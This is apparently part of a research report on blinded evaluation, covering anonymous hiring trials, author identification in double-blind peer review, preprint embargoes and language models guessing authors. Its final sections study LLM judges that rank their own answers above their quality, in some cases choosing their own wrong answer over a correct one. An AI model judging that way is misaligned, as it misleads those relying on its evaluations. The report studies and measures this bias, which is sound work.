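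The Finnish trial is the main evidence that gains can last. The City of Helsinki ran it from February to December 2020. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared 13 job titles covered by the scheme with the city's other jobs, before and after the trial began. In principle, managers could not opt out. The human resources department sent them a summary of each application, and they saw the full files only after choosing whom to interview.

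Across the city's vacancies, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. Anonymity raised the foreign-named applicants' chance by about 5 percentage points relative to the others, enough to close the gap. Their chance of getting the job rose by as much or slightly more. Those who got jobs earned about as much and stayed about as long as people hired in the usual way, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference in either direction.

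The hiring result is based on only 62 recorded hires, from 99 vacancies and 2,773 applicants. About 2% of applicants got a job, so a 5-percentage-point rise for one group is very large by comparison. The city also lacked a record of who was hired more often for these vacancies than for others. Managers could apparently avoid the rule, because Kanninen and colleagues could confirm that only 44 of the 99 vacancies were anonymous. They blame this partly on the work staff had to do by hand.

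If the result is real, one possible reason why Helsinki differed from France is compulsion. Another is that Helsinki hid more. Its summaries left out the name, address, age, language skills and place of study, as in a thorough version of the French scheme, and also the dates of past jobs, showing only their total length. French recruiters could see a gap in employment without knowing whose it was, whereas Helsinki's managers could not see most gaps, so applicants there had less need of allowances for them. The two trials covered different countries, jobs and years, so comparing them can only suggest this explanation.

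### Who applies when names are hidden

Those trials don't measure whether anonymity changes who applies, and some people will apply only if they expect a fair reading. In Helsinki, the advertisements said that recruitment would be anonymous, and the jobs drew more applications. Women's share of applicants rose by about 6 percentage points. The share with foreign-sounding names fell by about 3 points, the opposite of what the city intended, though the drop was not statistically significant. Kanninen and colleagues suggest that the promise of anonymity may have made some people with such names suspect that the city had hired few foreigners before.

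*Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a simulated labour market with paid online participants in the United States. Candidates took a short coding test, then chose repeatedly between a sure payment and applying for a job that paid more if a recruiter picked them. Their résumés showed their education, favourite subject and answers to two randomly chosen test questions. In half of the choices, the résumé also gave the candidate's sex and whether they were over 45.

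Recruiters who saw these details hired fewer women than men with the same résumé, mainly among the strongest candidates. Blinding the résumé made women more willing to apply and did not change men's willingness. Candidates who scored better on the test preferred blind applications more strongly, so blinding both widened and improved the applicant pool.

The researchers then told every candidate, truthfully, that a particular recruiter would have turned them down, and chose at random whether that recruiter had seen a blind résumé. Rejection made everyone less willing to apply again, but blind rejection discouraged women and older candidates more than rejection by a recruiter who knew their sex and age. Candidates who suspect prejudice can blame it for a rejection, but not if the recruiter saw only their qualifications. Blinding therefore attracts women at first but drives more of them away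 after they are rejected, which may matter in real job searches, where most applications fail.

Overall, the blind market hired people who were at least as skilled as those hired in the non-blind market, and at least as many women and older workers. The benefit was larger when recruiters hired only a small share of applicants. However, the participants did not have to do the job, and nobody's career depended on the outcome.

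Real applicants seem to want anonymity. Boring and colleagues obtained records of about 1.3 million applications that French jobseekers made in 2014 and 2015 through a quick online service, which let them choose whether the recruiter would see their name. About 80% kept it hidden, whereas most authors at IOP's journals left their names on their papers. Part of the difference may be because recruiters saw a name only if the applicant authorised it. People also hid their names more often as they made more applications, perhaps because rejections led them to suspect that their name was the problem.

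### When blinding backfires

Blinding is likely to hurt the people it is meant to help if evaluators already favour them, or if the remaining information makes them look worse than they are and only the hidden information explains why. Both seem to have been true in France. An employer can check for existing favouritism by comparing interview rates for similar résumés before removing names, and can reduce the second problem by also hiding misleading details, as Helsinki did with dates. Neither step prevents interviewers from discriminating once they meet the candidates.

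When blinding is voluntary, the evaluators who most need it can refuse. After its trial, Helsinki let managers choose whether to use blinding, and those who opted in were younger and more often men and Finnish speakers than those who did not. Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of how much any manager discriminated, so they could not tell whether the volunteers needed blinding more or less than the other managers.

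Behaghel and colleagues concluded in 2011 that France should not extend anonymous résumés to all firms. They recommended instead that employers warn recruiters about the tendency to prefer people like themselves, and have a wider mix of people choose résumés. In 2015 a working group commissioned by the prime minister cited their results and the cost and difficulty of anonymising applications, and the labour minister announced that the government would drop the policy. A government-commissioned report the following year recommended further trials.

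## How often blinded reviewers learn who the authors are

A recruiter who shortlists from anonymous applications learns who the candidates are at the interview. A blinded referee usually doesn't meet the authors, but reads a long text on a narrow subject by people who have probably written about it before. The referee can sometimes identify them from the topic, the references or a copy already online.

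Referees often identified authors before papers went online. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (Yim, Nadan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Blank's experiment at the American Economic Review in the 1980s, nearly half of the referees who received papers without names could say who had written them. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) cite older studies from several fields in which the names stayed hidden in only 53% to 73% of cases.

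### Guesses at three software conferences

A later and more detailed count comes from three 2016 conferences on software engineering and programming languages (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI). The review forms included questions on whether reviewers thought they knew at least one author and, if so, who it was and what the guess was based on. Only the conference chairs saw the answers. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) analysed the 2,819 reviews, counting a guess as correct if it named at least one author.

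| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with a guess | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Guesses that were correct | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Reviews with no correct guess | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| Papers | 334 | 196 | 288 |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Same, if correct guesses fell at random | 27% | 62% | 57% |

Reviewers who guessed an author's identity were usually right, but most didn't guess. Of every 100 OOPSLA reviews, 30 included a guess, and about 26 of those were right. The share of papers with at least one correct guess is higher, because each paper had three or four reviewers.

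The last row of the table gives the calculated share of papers that would have had a correct guess if every review had been equally likely to contain one. The actual shares are lower, clearly so at OOPSLA and PLDI, so the correct guesses must have been concentrated on the same papers. Le Goues and colleagues found the same pattern in another way. At PLDI, 13% of papers drew three or more guesses each and received 40% of all guesses. Better anonymisation of a few papers would have prevented many of the leaks.

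At ASE, reviewers attributed 75 of their guesses to the paper's topic, 31 to an obvious giveaway such as a reference to the authors' earlier work, their dataset or their code, 21 to having read or reviewed a draft, and 3 to having heard a talk. In about 40% of the reviews with a guess at the other two conferences, the reviewer said that the citations had revealed the authors. Authors can rewrite a careless citation or remove a link to their code, but they can't change the topic. Yim and colleagues point out that in robotics the hardware in the photographs may exist in only one laboratory.

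Reviewers also rated their own expertise on each paper. Experts guessed most often. At PLDI, for example, they guessed in 34% of their reviews, compared with 20% for self-described informed outsiders. But the experts' guesses were not significantly more accurate, except that outsiders at PLDI did worse than everyone else. A likely reason is that people tend to name an author only when they feel fairly sure. Experts feel sure more often because they know more of the field, but an outsider who recognises a project may be just as reliable about it.

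Experts still identify authors more often than outsiders do, because they guess more often. At PLDI, about 25% of expert reviews contained a correct guess, compared with about 10% of outsiders' reviews (the guess rate multiplied by the accuracy rate). Blinding therefore fails more often for experts, whose opinions probably carry the most weight.

Recognised papers also did better at two of the conferences, though the cause is unclear. PLDI accepted 7% of the papers whose authors nobody tried to guess and 22% of those with at least one correct guess. But it also accepted 25% of the papers for which every guess was wrong, so recognition can't be the whole explanation. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to attribute work they like to researchers they know. Names could still have had an effect, since a wrong guess could raise a score if the reviewer believed it. At ASE, acceptance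 hardly varied with guessing.

These rates are probably a little low, since some reviewers may have had a name in mind and left the question blank. But the question may also have prompted people to think about authorship. All the researchers had helped to run the conferences and supported double-blind review.

### How much of the name's effect survives

Blinding still reduces the effect of an author's name when some reviewers work out who the author is. Suppose that showing the name adds half a point to a famous author's score and changes nobody else's, which is roughly the pattern at Functional Ecology. Suppose also that 20% of blinded reviews come from reviewers who have worked out the author, and that this is equally likely for every paper. Famous authors then gain 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points on average, a fifth of what they would gain if every reviewer saw the name.

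Reviewers are unlikely to recognise all authors equally often. Say one paper in five has a famous author, and reviewers recognise half of those papers but only one in eight of the others. The overall rate is still 20%, but famous authors now keep 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points, half of the original effect. A conference that measures only its overall guess rate can't tell whether reviewers recognise famous authors more often, and Le Goues and colleagues did not separate well-known authors from the rest.

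Failing to recognise the author can also give a reviewer some reason to think the author is obscure. In the second example, famous authors wrote one in five of all the papers but only one in eight of the unrecognised ones. Reviewers can make a similar inference about anonymous papers when anonymity is optional and well-known authors decline it.

When blinded reviewers learn who the authors are, trials underestimate the effect of blinding. If a random half of Blank's blinded referees knew the author, the difference she measured between named and nameless papers was about half of what complete anonymity would have produced.

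### Papers already online

Researchers in many fields now post preprints, public versions of their papers with the authors' names on them, before peer review has finished. In machine learning, most of them use a server called arXiv. Anyone who searches the web for the title of a blinded submission may find the names within seconds.

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with 4,699 reviewers, and the Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), with 190. In an anonymous survey, they asked reviewers whether they had searched for a paper assigned to them, not counting papers they had come across by accident. At ICML, 269 of the 753 respondents (36%) said they had, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC.

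Rastogi and colleagues think the true share of reviewers who searched may be higher, because those who did may have avoided the survey. It may also be lower, since only 16% of ICML's reviewers replied. If no nonrespondents had searched, the share would be about 6% at ICML and 22% at EC. Even a reviewer who looked for every assigned ICML paper would have found only about a third of them on arXiv, because about 36% of submissions were there before review ended.

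Other reviewers had already seen the paper. For submissions on arXiv, ICML's reviewers said in 8.4% of cases that they had come across the paper outside reviewing, which is roughly 3% of all reviews when submissions that weren't online are included. EC asked reviewers about papers in their area that they were not reviewing, and the figure for online papers was 20.5%, perhaps because the field is smaller and more people know each other's work.

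Papers from prestigious institutions were a little more visible. At ICML, reviewers had seen 10.9% of the online papers with an author from a top-ten institution and 7.2% of the others. EC had a similar gap (21.9% and 18.3%), but it was not statistically significant. Better-ranked institutions were also more likely to post preprints, which adds to the difference in visibility. Both findings are correlations, and Rastogi and colleagues note that top institutions may work more on fashionable topics, which would attract readers regardless of who wrote the papers.

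### Whether papers already online do better

If preprints reveal names, and names help famous authors, then famous authors should gain more than others from having their papers online during review. Several researchers have looked for this effect at ICLR, but none could assign papers to be online or offline, so all their results are correlations.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues studied about 5,000 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020 and divided them into four groups by how prominent the authors were. Papers that were online before or during review had a higher acceptance rate than other papers in the most prominent group and a lower one in the least prominent group, though the difference in the least prominent group was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of prominence. The pattern for scores was clearest among reviewers who reported little experience in the area. That fits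 the arithmetic at the start of the report, in which reviewers who judge the work less precisely rely more on the author's name. But well-known authors may choose to post their best papers, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues call their results "purely correlational".

One way to reduce this problem is to compare papers with equal reviewer scores, as Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) did for ICLR 2020 in *An Open Review of OpenReview*. For papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, being on arXiv during review was associated with a better chance of acceptance, equivalent to about 0.67 points on the average score. For the other top ten institutions, and for those outside the top ten, the advantage was below 0.1 points and not significant. The researchers chose the first three universities because they had already shown the largest advantages in the same data, and a group picked that way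 will tend to stand out. Papers from Microsoft did half a point worse than their scores predicted, for no obvious reason.

ICML's data from 2021, however, do not support the idea that preprints helped prestigious authors get their papers accepted. If names had been helping them, the link between institution rank and acceptance should have been stronger for papers that were online. Rastogi and colleagues instead found a correlation of 0.11 for papers that were online and 0.16 for papers that were not. The test is indirect, because they ran the comparison to check whether authors were selecting which papers to post.

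*Bias at the Borderline* covers 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 whose scores fell close to the acceptance line. The decision on these papers belongs to an area chair, a senior researcher who reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. The study found a penalty for less prestigious authors almost only where a preprint existed. Papers from outside Western, rich, democratic countries followed the same pattern, with a penalty of 2.6 points where a preprint existed and a small advantage where it did not. Mixed-gender and female author teams had no penalty with or without a preprint.

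The overall gap by prestige is less certain than these results suggest. When the researchers shuffled the prestige labels at random thousands of times, they often got a gap as large as the real one in the 2019 to 2025 data. They then repeated the analysis on data from ICLR 2026, as they had committed to do before collecting it. The gap was 2.8 points, and shuffling produced one that large only about 3% of the time. This makes the gap more believable, but it doesn't confirm that preprints explain it, because nobody knows whether a given area chair had seen the preprint.

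If area chairs do use authors' names, they may be inferring quality from them accurately. If they held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, the papers they accepted from those authors should have been better than equally scored papers from top institutions. The papers from less prestigious authors received fewer citations instead. This is weak evidence about quality, because prestige itself attracts citations, but accurate statistical discrimination would produce the same pattern. Double-blind review is meant to prevent that kind of inference as well as prejudice, so area chairs who learned names from preprints and used them to judge papers would defeat its purpose even if their inferences were accurate.

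### Embargoes, publicity bans and open preprints

Conferences have tried stopping authors from posting preprints, letting them post but not advertise, and setting no rule at all. Starting in 2018, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, barred authors from posting or updating a preprint under their own names between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* allowed anonymous preprints in that period, but few platforms accepted them.

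Of the 1,934 ICML submissions on arXiv, 918 had appeared there in the month before the deadline, and reviewers had seen these about as often as the ones posted earlier. A one-month embargo on posting would therefore have hidden at most about half of the papers that reviewers had seen, and fewer if authors had responded by posting sooner.

Some ACL authors did post sooner. For *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) interviewed a graduate student at a leading institution who said well-resourced groups could get around the embargo by finishing a month early. Critics also argued that the embargo hurt early-career researchers, who couldn't publicise their work while job hunting and risked someone else posting a similar result first. Groups with established reputations had less to lose by waiting.

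ACL dropped the embargo for submissions from February 2024. Authors must still anonymise the submission itself, but may post and discuss the work under their own names. ACL asks them not to overpublicise it, because it needs to find qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. ACL Rolling Review, the system that collects reviews for ACL conferences, said it would give priority to reviews by people who don't know who the authors are. It also instructs reviewers in its guidelines to read the paper before looking for related work, to avoid searching for the submission itself, and to disclose if they learn or can guess who wrote it.

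Pranav and colleagues tracked about 47,000 papers in ACL's venues and found that the share posted as preprints before the submission deadline rose from 20% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. In 2025 the share was 52% for the 50 institutions with the most publications and 36% for institutions ranked below 250. In 2019 it was about 8% for both groups.

Pranav and colleagues also looked at 1,923 reviews of accepted papers. When reviewers said they knew an author, papers from the top 50 institutions averaged 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.21 when they did not. At other institutions the difference was 0.1 points or less and not significant. They argue that restricting the data to accepted papers controls for quality, but accepted papers still differ in quality, and reviewers may be more likely to know who wrote the stronger ones. This is another correlation, and it does not show how many less prominent authors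 lost a place because of the higher scores.

Researchers in the field don't seem to want the embargo back. Of 75 who answered a survey, 76% agreed that preprints benefit well-resourced institutions more, but only 20% thought that preprinting affected whether their own papers were accepted. Pranav and colleagues conclude that the embargo did not protect underrepresented researchers, and recommend better reviews, lower conference costs and mentoring instead. The survey was small and self-selected, though, and more than half of the respondents belonged to groups for underrepresented communities.

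Machine-learning conferences have mostly allowed preprints. In 2026 ICML lets authors post their papers and give talks about them during review, but forbids them to advertise the work as an ICML submission. It also tells reviewers not to search for the papers they are assigned, but admits that this is "not something we can explicitly enforce". ICLR allowed preprints before decisions for its 2026 conference. As of 2022, according to Rastogi and colleagues, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, did not prohibit preprints, and CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, banned authors from promoting submissions on social media. INFOCOM, a conference on computer networks, prohibited preprints until papers were accepted.

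A publicity ban makes reviewers less likely to come across a paper by chance, but it doesn't stop them from searching for it. Rastogi and colleagues suggest asking authors to submit the paper with a different title and a reworded abstract, so that a search is less likely to find the online version. Bharadhwaj and colleagues would have arXiv hide authors' names while a paper is under review. That would keep most of the benefit of early posting, but only if authors also stopped announcing their own work.

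The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review partly because it was hard to keep authors anonymous. An embargo would have been a poor alternative in economics, where a paper can take several years from submission to publication. But leaks alone are a weak reason to drop blinding, since hiding names made a difference in Blank's experiment despite them. The association's case depends more on whether blinding reduces the effect of names enough to justify its drawbacks. Le Goues and colleagues report that the chairs of the three software conferences found the extra work minor, partly because conference software now handles conflicts of interest.

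### Language models as guessers

Banning preprints wouldn't keep authors anonymous if a reviewer could ask a language model who wrote the paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested how well models can identify authors from the title and abstract alone. They used papers published after the models' training data ended and excluded any with earlier versions on arXiv, so that the models could not recall the authors from their training data. In each trial, the model received five names, including one real author, usually the last listed. It ranked the names and gave each a confidence score.

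When the real author was listed with four researchers on similar topics, the model Qwen2.5-72B put the real author first 42% of the time, and Llama 3-70B did so 40% of the time. Qwen's figure rose to 69% when the other four names were drawn at random from all fields, and Llama's fell to 37% when a different database picked closer matches. The models therefore seem to identify authors mostly by matching the topic to the information they have about each researcher, which is also how most ASE reviewers guessed.

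Gloire and Mitra gave the same task to twenty graduate researchers, who judged five papers each and put the real author first 11% of the time. Picking one of the five names at random would be right 20% of the time, so the researchers did worse than chance. If they had made 100 independent random guesses, they would have got 11 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. They also ranked the real author last in 39% of cases. Gloire and Mitra attribute the poor result to how little an abstract reveals, but that would explain a score near 20%, not one well below it. Perhaps the researchers chose other names because they were better known. Gloire and Mitra describe the model as nearly four times as good as the researchers, but chance is the safer comparison, and the models did about twice as well as chance.

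The list of five also makes the task much easier than the one a reviewer faces, because it always includes the real author, while a reviewer's own list of suspects may not. When Gloire and Mitra asked models in pilot tests to name likely authors without a list, the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse. The result is therefore better read as evidence that a model can help a reviewer who already has a few people in mind. When Qwen narrowed the five names to about two, the real author was among those kept 62% of the time, compared with about 39% for a random pair.

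The models identified a paper's least-published author nearly as well as its most-published one. If that holds for open guessing, language models would weaken anonymity for unknown authors as well as famous ones, whereas preprints weaken it less for unknown authors.

Both models date from 2024 and had no access to the internet. Gloire and Mitra were testing inference, so they left out commercial systems, which might look up the answer. Reviewers have no reason to avoid those systems. Stronger models may infer authorship better, but if a paper is already online, a model with a search tool needs only its title to find out who wrote it.

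## Language-model judges ranking their own answers, with names hidden and shown

Human referees seldom review their own work, but LLM judges often do, because developers who compare several models commonly use one of them as the judge. Each request to a model is processed separately, so the judge has no record of writing any of the answers, and the standard prompts don't name the models that wrote them. Researchers have still found judges that rate their own model's output higher than its quality warrants, which they call self-preference.

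Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is a misleading measure of self-preference, because a good model may be right to prefer its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, judge the same pairs of answers to everyday requests. Qwen chose its own answer 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seems to have favoured itself by 2.3 points. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself.

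This conclusion depends on how reliable the panel is. The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with human ones on 100 requests, using a different pair of models. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time, but the two agreed on only 74 of the 100 requests. A panel like this can estimate an overall win rate much better than it can judge a single comparison.

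Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, needed no panel because they used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice factual questions and short programs that had to pass tests. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often (correlations of about 0.8) and judged more accurately. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the strongest judges were right at least 95% of the time when they chose their own answer.

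Those judges did badly on the few problems they had answered wrongly themselves. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% in factual questions. Choosing one's own answer when the other is objectively better is called harmful self-preference. In this study, stronger models made fewer mistakes but showed more harmful self-preference when they did make them.

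### Deserved and undeserved votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, combine these two sides in one formula. Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. The deserved rate is how often the judge chooses its own answer in those pairs, and the undeserved rate is how often it does so in the rest. Bias is the judge's overall rate of choosing itself minus its accuracy, which works out as

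Bias = (1 − accuracy) × undeserved rate − accuracy × (1 − deserved rate)

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly chooses its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. It chooses its own answer in 63 of those 70, a deserved rate of 90%, and in 15 of the other 30, an undeserved rate of 50%. In total it chooses its own answer 78 times, 8 more than it should, so its bias is 8 percentage points. The formula gives the same result: 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08.

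This measure can report a bias even when a judge picks at random, ignoring who wrote each answer. Both of that judge's rates are 50%. If its model writes the better answer in 30 of 100 pairs, the formula gives a bias of +20 points, and if its model writes the better answer in 70, the bias is −20. The undeserved rate of 50% also looks alarming on its own. To show self-preference, a study needs to compare the judge's votes with something else. The two main comparisons researchers have tried are with other judges reading the same answer and with the same judge reading someone else's answer.

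### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that practising American physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, including its own. The researchers removed the models' names, shuffled the answers and told the judges not to infer which model had written which. Each judge scored every answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst without ties, which produced 4,960 rankings in total.

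Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the seven outside judges give an answer minus the rank that its own model gives it. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places. The bias can be positive even when a model ranks its own answer low. If the outside judges all rank an answer seventh and its own model ranks it sixth, the bias is +1, although the model has placed five rivals above itself. Because all the judges rank the same text, a model's bias doesn't rise or fall simply because it writes well or badly.

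On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than outside judges did (95% range 1.18 to 1.26). The largest possible shift in a list of eight is seven places. The first two columns of figures in the table are calculated from the study's published win rates and biases.

| Model | Average rank from outside judges | Average rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
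| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, including the two Qwen models, whose answers nearly every judge ranked near the bottom. A measure based on wins would not have shown this preference in the smaller Qwen model, which ranked its own answer above a rival's only 19% of the time.

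The figure for Claude Opus 5 probably understates its self-preference. Outside judges already ranked its answers second on average, so its measured bias could not exceed about one place, and it came close to that limit. The limit was much higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers outside judges ranked in the middle of the list. It is therefore risky to compare the eight figures as if they measured the same trait.

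Ansari and colleagues also compared scores, which gave a different result from ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the outside judges did. No other judge in the study marked itself down as much, yet Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of its competitors'. Terra probably marks everything harshly, which lowers its scores without affecting the order. Researchers who look only at scores could mistake a strict judge for one biased against its own answers.

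Across medical specialties, the bias ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a spread that chance could explain. In a second experiment, the models held simulated consultations with a patient played by a model from another company. The average bias there was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

### Models from the same family

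Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show whether judges also favour the other model's answer.

If the two published averages are plain averages over the same answers, they can be used to roughly separate the own judge's advantage over judges from other families (s) from the sibling's advantage over those judges (f). The family figure is the average of the two, so (s + f)/2 = 1.27. The original figure compares the own judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so s − f/7 = 1.22. Together these give s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. If siblings showed no preference for each other, f would be 0 and the family figure would be only about 0.61.

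So a model that did not write the answer seems to favour it nearly as much as the model that did. This is hard to explain by a judge recognising and rewarding its own work, unless it mistakes its sibling's work for its own. Shared training is a simpler explanation, since it could give both models similar standards for a good answer.

### The same questions with the names shown

Ansari and colleagues then tested blinding directly by labelling every answer to 200 of the questions with its model's name and running all eight judges again. Self-preference was +1.24 places with the names hidden and +1.15 with them shown. The difference of 0.09 places is statistically significant (95% range 0.04 to 0.15) but only about 8% of the effect. Seven of the eight judges shifted in the same direction, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 was significant after correcting for testing eight judges separately.

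Hiding the names did not remove the judges' preference for their own answers, and may have slightly increased it. Reviewers in the human trials needed to see the name, or something else that identified the author, to favour that author, but these judges could favour their own answers from the text alone. Removing model names from a comparison therefore does not make a judge neutral towards its own model.

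The test could miss an effect of names on LLM judges, because Answer Rank Bias captures only disagreements between a model and the other judges. If every judge moved Claude's answers up one place on seeing its name, the outside judges' ranks and Claude's own would shift together. Answer Rank Bias would not change, even though the label had changed the final ranking. Huber and colleagues found this kind of shared regard for a famous name among human referees of the laureate's paper. Detecting it takes an experiment that puts different names on the same text.

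The small drop could mean that judges marked their own answers down once they saw the label, or that outside judges came closer to agreeing with the judge that wrote the answer. The published figures include only the gap between the two, so it is also unclear which happened.

### Someone else's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, between the judge's own answer and another model's, and reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They started from the randomly choosing judge described earlier. A model that could not solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution, much as a student who can't work out an answer may guess on a multiple-choice question. If such a judge chooses its own wrong answer half the time, it may just be guessing.

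To separate self-preference from difficulty with the question, researchers took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that competitor, and had the judge vote again. If the judge votes for its own worse answer with 45% probability and for the other model's with 40%, only the 5-point excess counts as self-preference. The other 40 points reflect how the judge treats any bad answer to a question it finds hard.

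The researchers applied this test to four earlier studies, including both of the 2025 studies above, with 16 models and about 37,000 comparisons. On average, votes for other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The results of half the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments showed either no self-preference or a preference for other models' answers. The table gives a few of the results.

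| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Everyday requests | 39% | +7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 points |

In the last row, GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Cases like this raise the headline average, but not by much. If each counts as exactly 100%, the average reduction across the judges and tasks in the study's main table is still about 86%.

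The judge's size matters more. Among the Qwen2.5 models judging factual questions, the excess rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest model to 19 for the largest. Large judges fail fewer questions, so their results depend on few cases (for example, 20 in mathematics for Qwen2.5-72B), but the trend suggests that the 90% figure may be too high for bigger judges. The models in the medical study are all newer than those Roytburg and colleagues tested, and most are probably much more capable.

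The other model's wrong answer may also be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, which would make the judge appear to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only models of similar accuracy, then using only answers with the same mistake, and got consistent but noisier results. Leaving out models from the judge's own family also made little difference.

### Uncertainty or a different standard

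Answer Rank Bias has no such control, so uncertainty could also explain the medical result for some judges. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in position 4.5 on average. If the outside judges put that model's answers seventh, the random judge would have a bias of +2.5 without any self-preference. A judge that agreed with the others on 87% of the questions and ranked at random on the remaining 13% would show the same bias as Qwen 3.8 27B, +0.32.

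For strong models, though, guessing would produce a negative bias. Outside judges put Claude Opus 5's answers second, and random ranking would move them down towards the middle. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which were also above the middle, yet all three models had clearly positive biases. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were almost exactly in the middle, at 4.7, so guessing could account for at most 0.2 of its 2.94 places. The simplest form of Roytburg and colleagues' objection, that the judge can't tell the answers apart, therefore leaves most of the average bias of 1.22 unexplained.

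A model may rank its own answer higher than outside judges do because it applies the same standard of quality when it answers and when it judges, without favouring itself as such. Suppose a model has learned in training that a certain drug is the best first treatment for some condition. It recommends that drug in its answer and marks down answers that recommend something else. It would rank its own answer highly, but it would do the same for any other model's answer that named the drug. Sibling models prefer each other's answers almost as much as their own, which points towards this explanation, since siblings probably share many of those standards. Ansari and colleagues describe the effect as an affinity for a model's own output.

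The study does not show whose standard is right. It measures a model's bias by comparing how it ranks its own answers with the outside judges' average, so if one model is correct about the drug and the other seven are wrong, the correct model appears biased. Physicians had not finished ranking the answers when Ansari and colleagues published. Until they do, the bias of +2.94 shows only that GPT-5.6 Sol disagrees with the rest of the panel about its own answers. It is possible, though not very likely, that Sol is the better judge.

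For many purposes, the cause of the bias hardly matters. A judge from the same family as one of two models would mislead a hospital choosing between them, whether the judge favoured its own style or its own view of medicine. Ansari and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models are the judges used most often in medical AI research, and the two OpenAI judges had the largest biases in their study.

A third design combines features of the other two, and its results suggest that self-preference is not universal. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two benchmark models score answers from 20 other models to 100 requests, and kept only pairs with nearly equal scores. For each judge, they recorded how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when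 neither was its own. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, choosing its own answer in 74% of these pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

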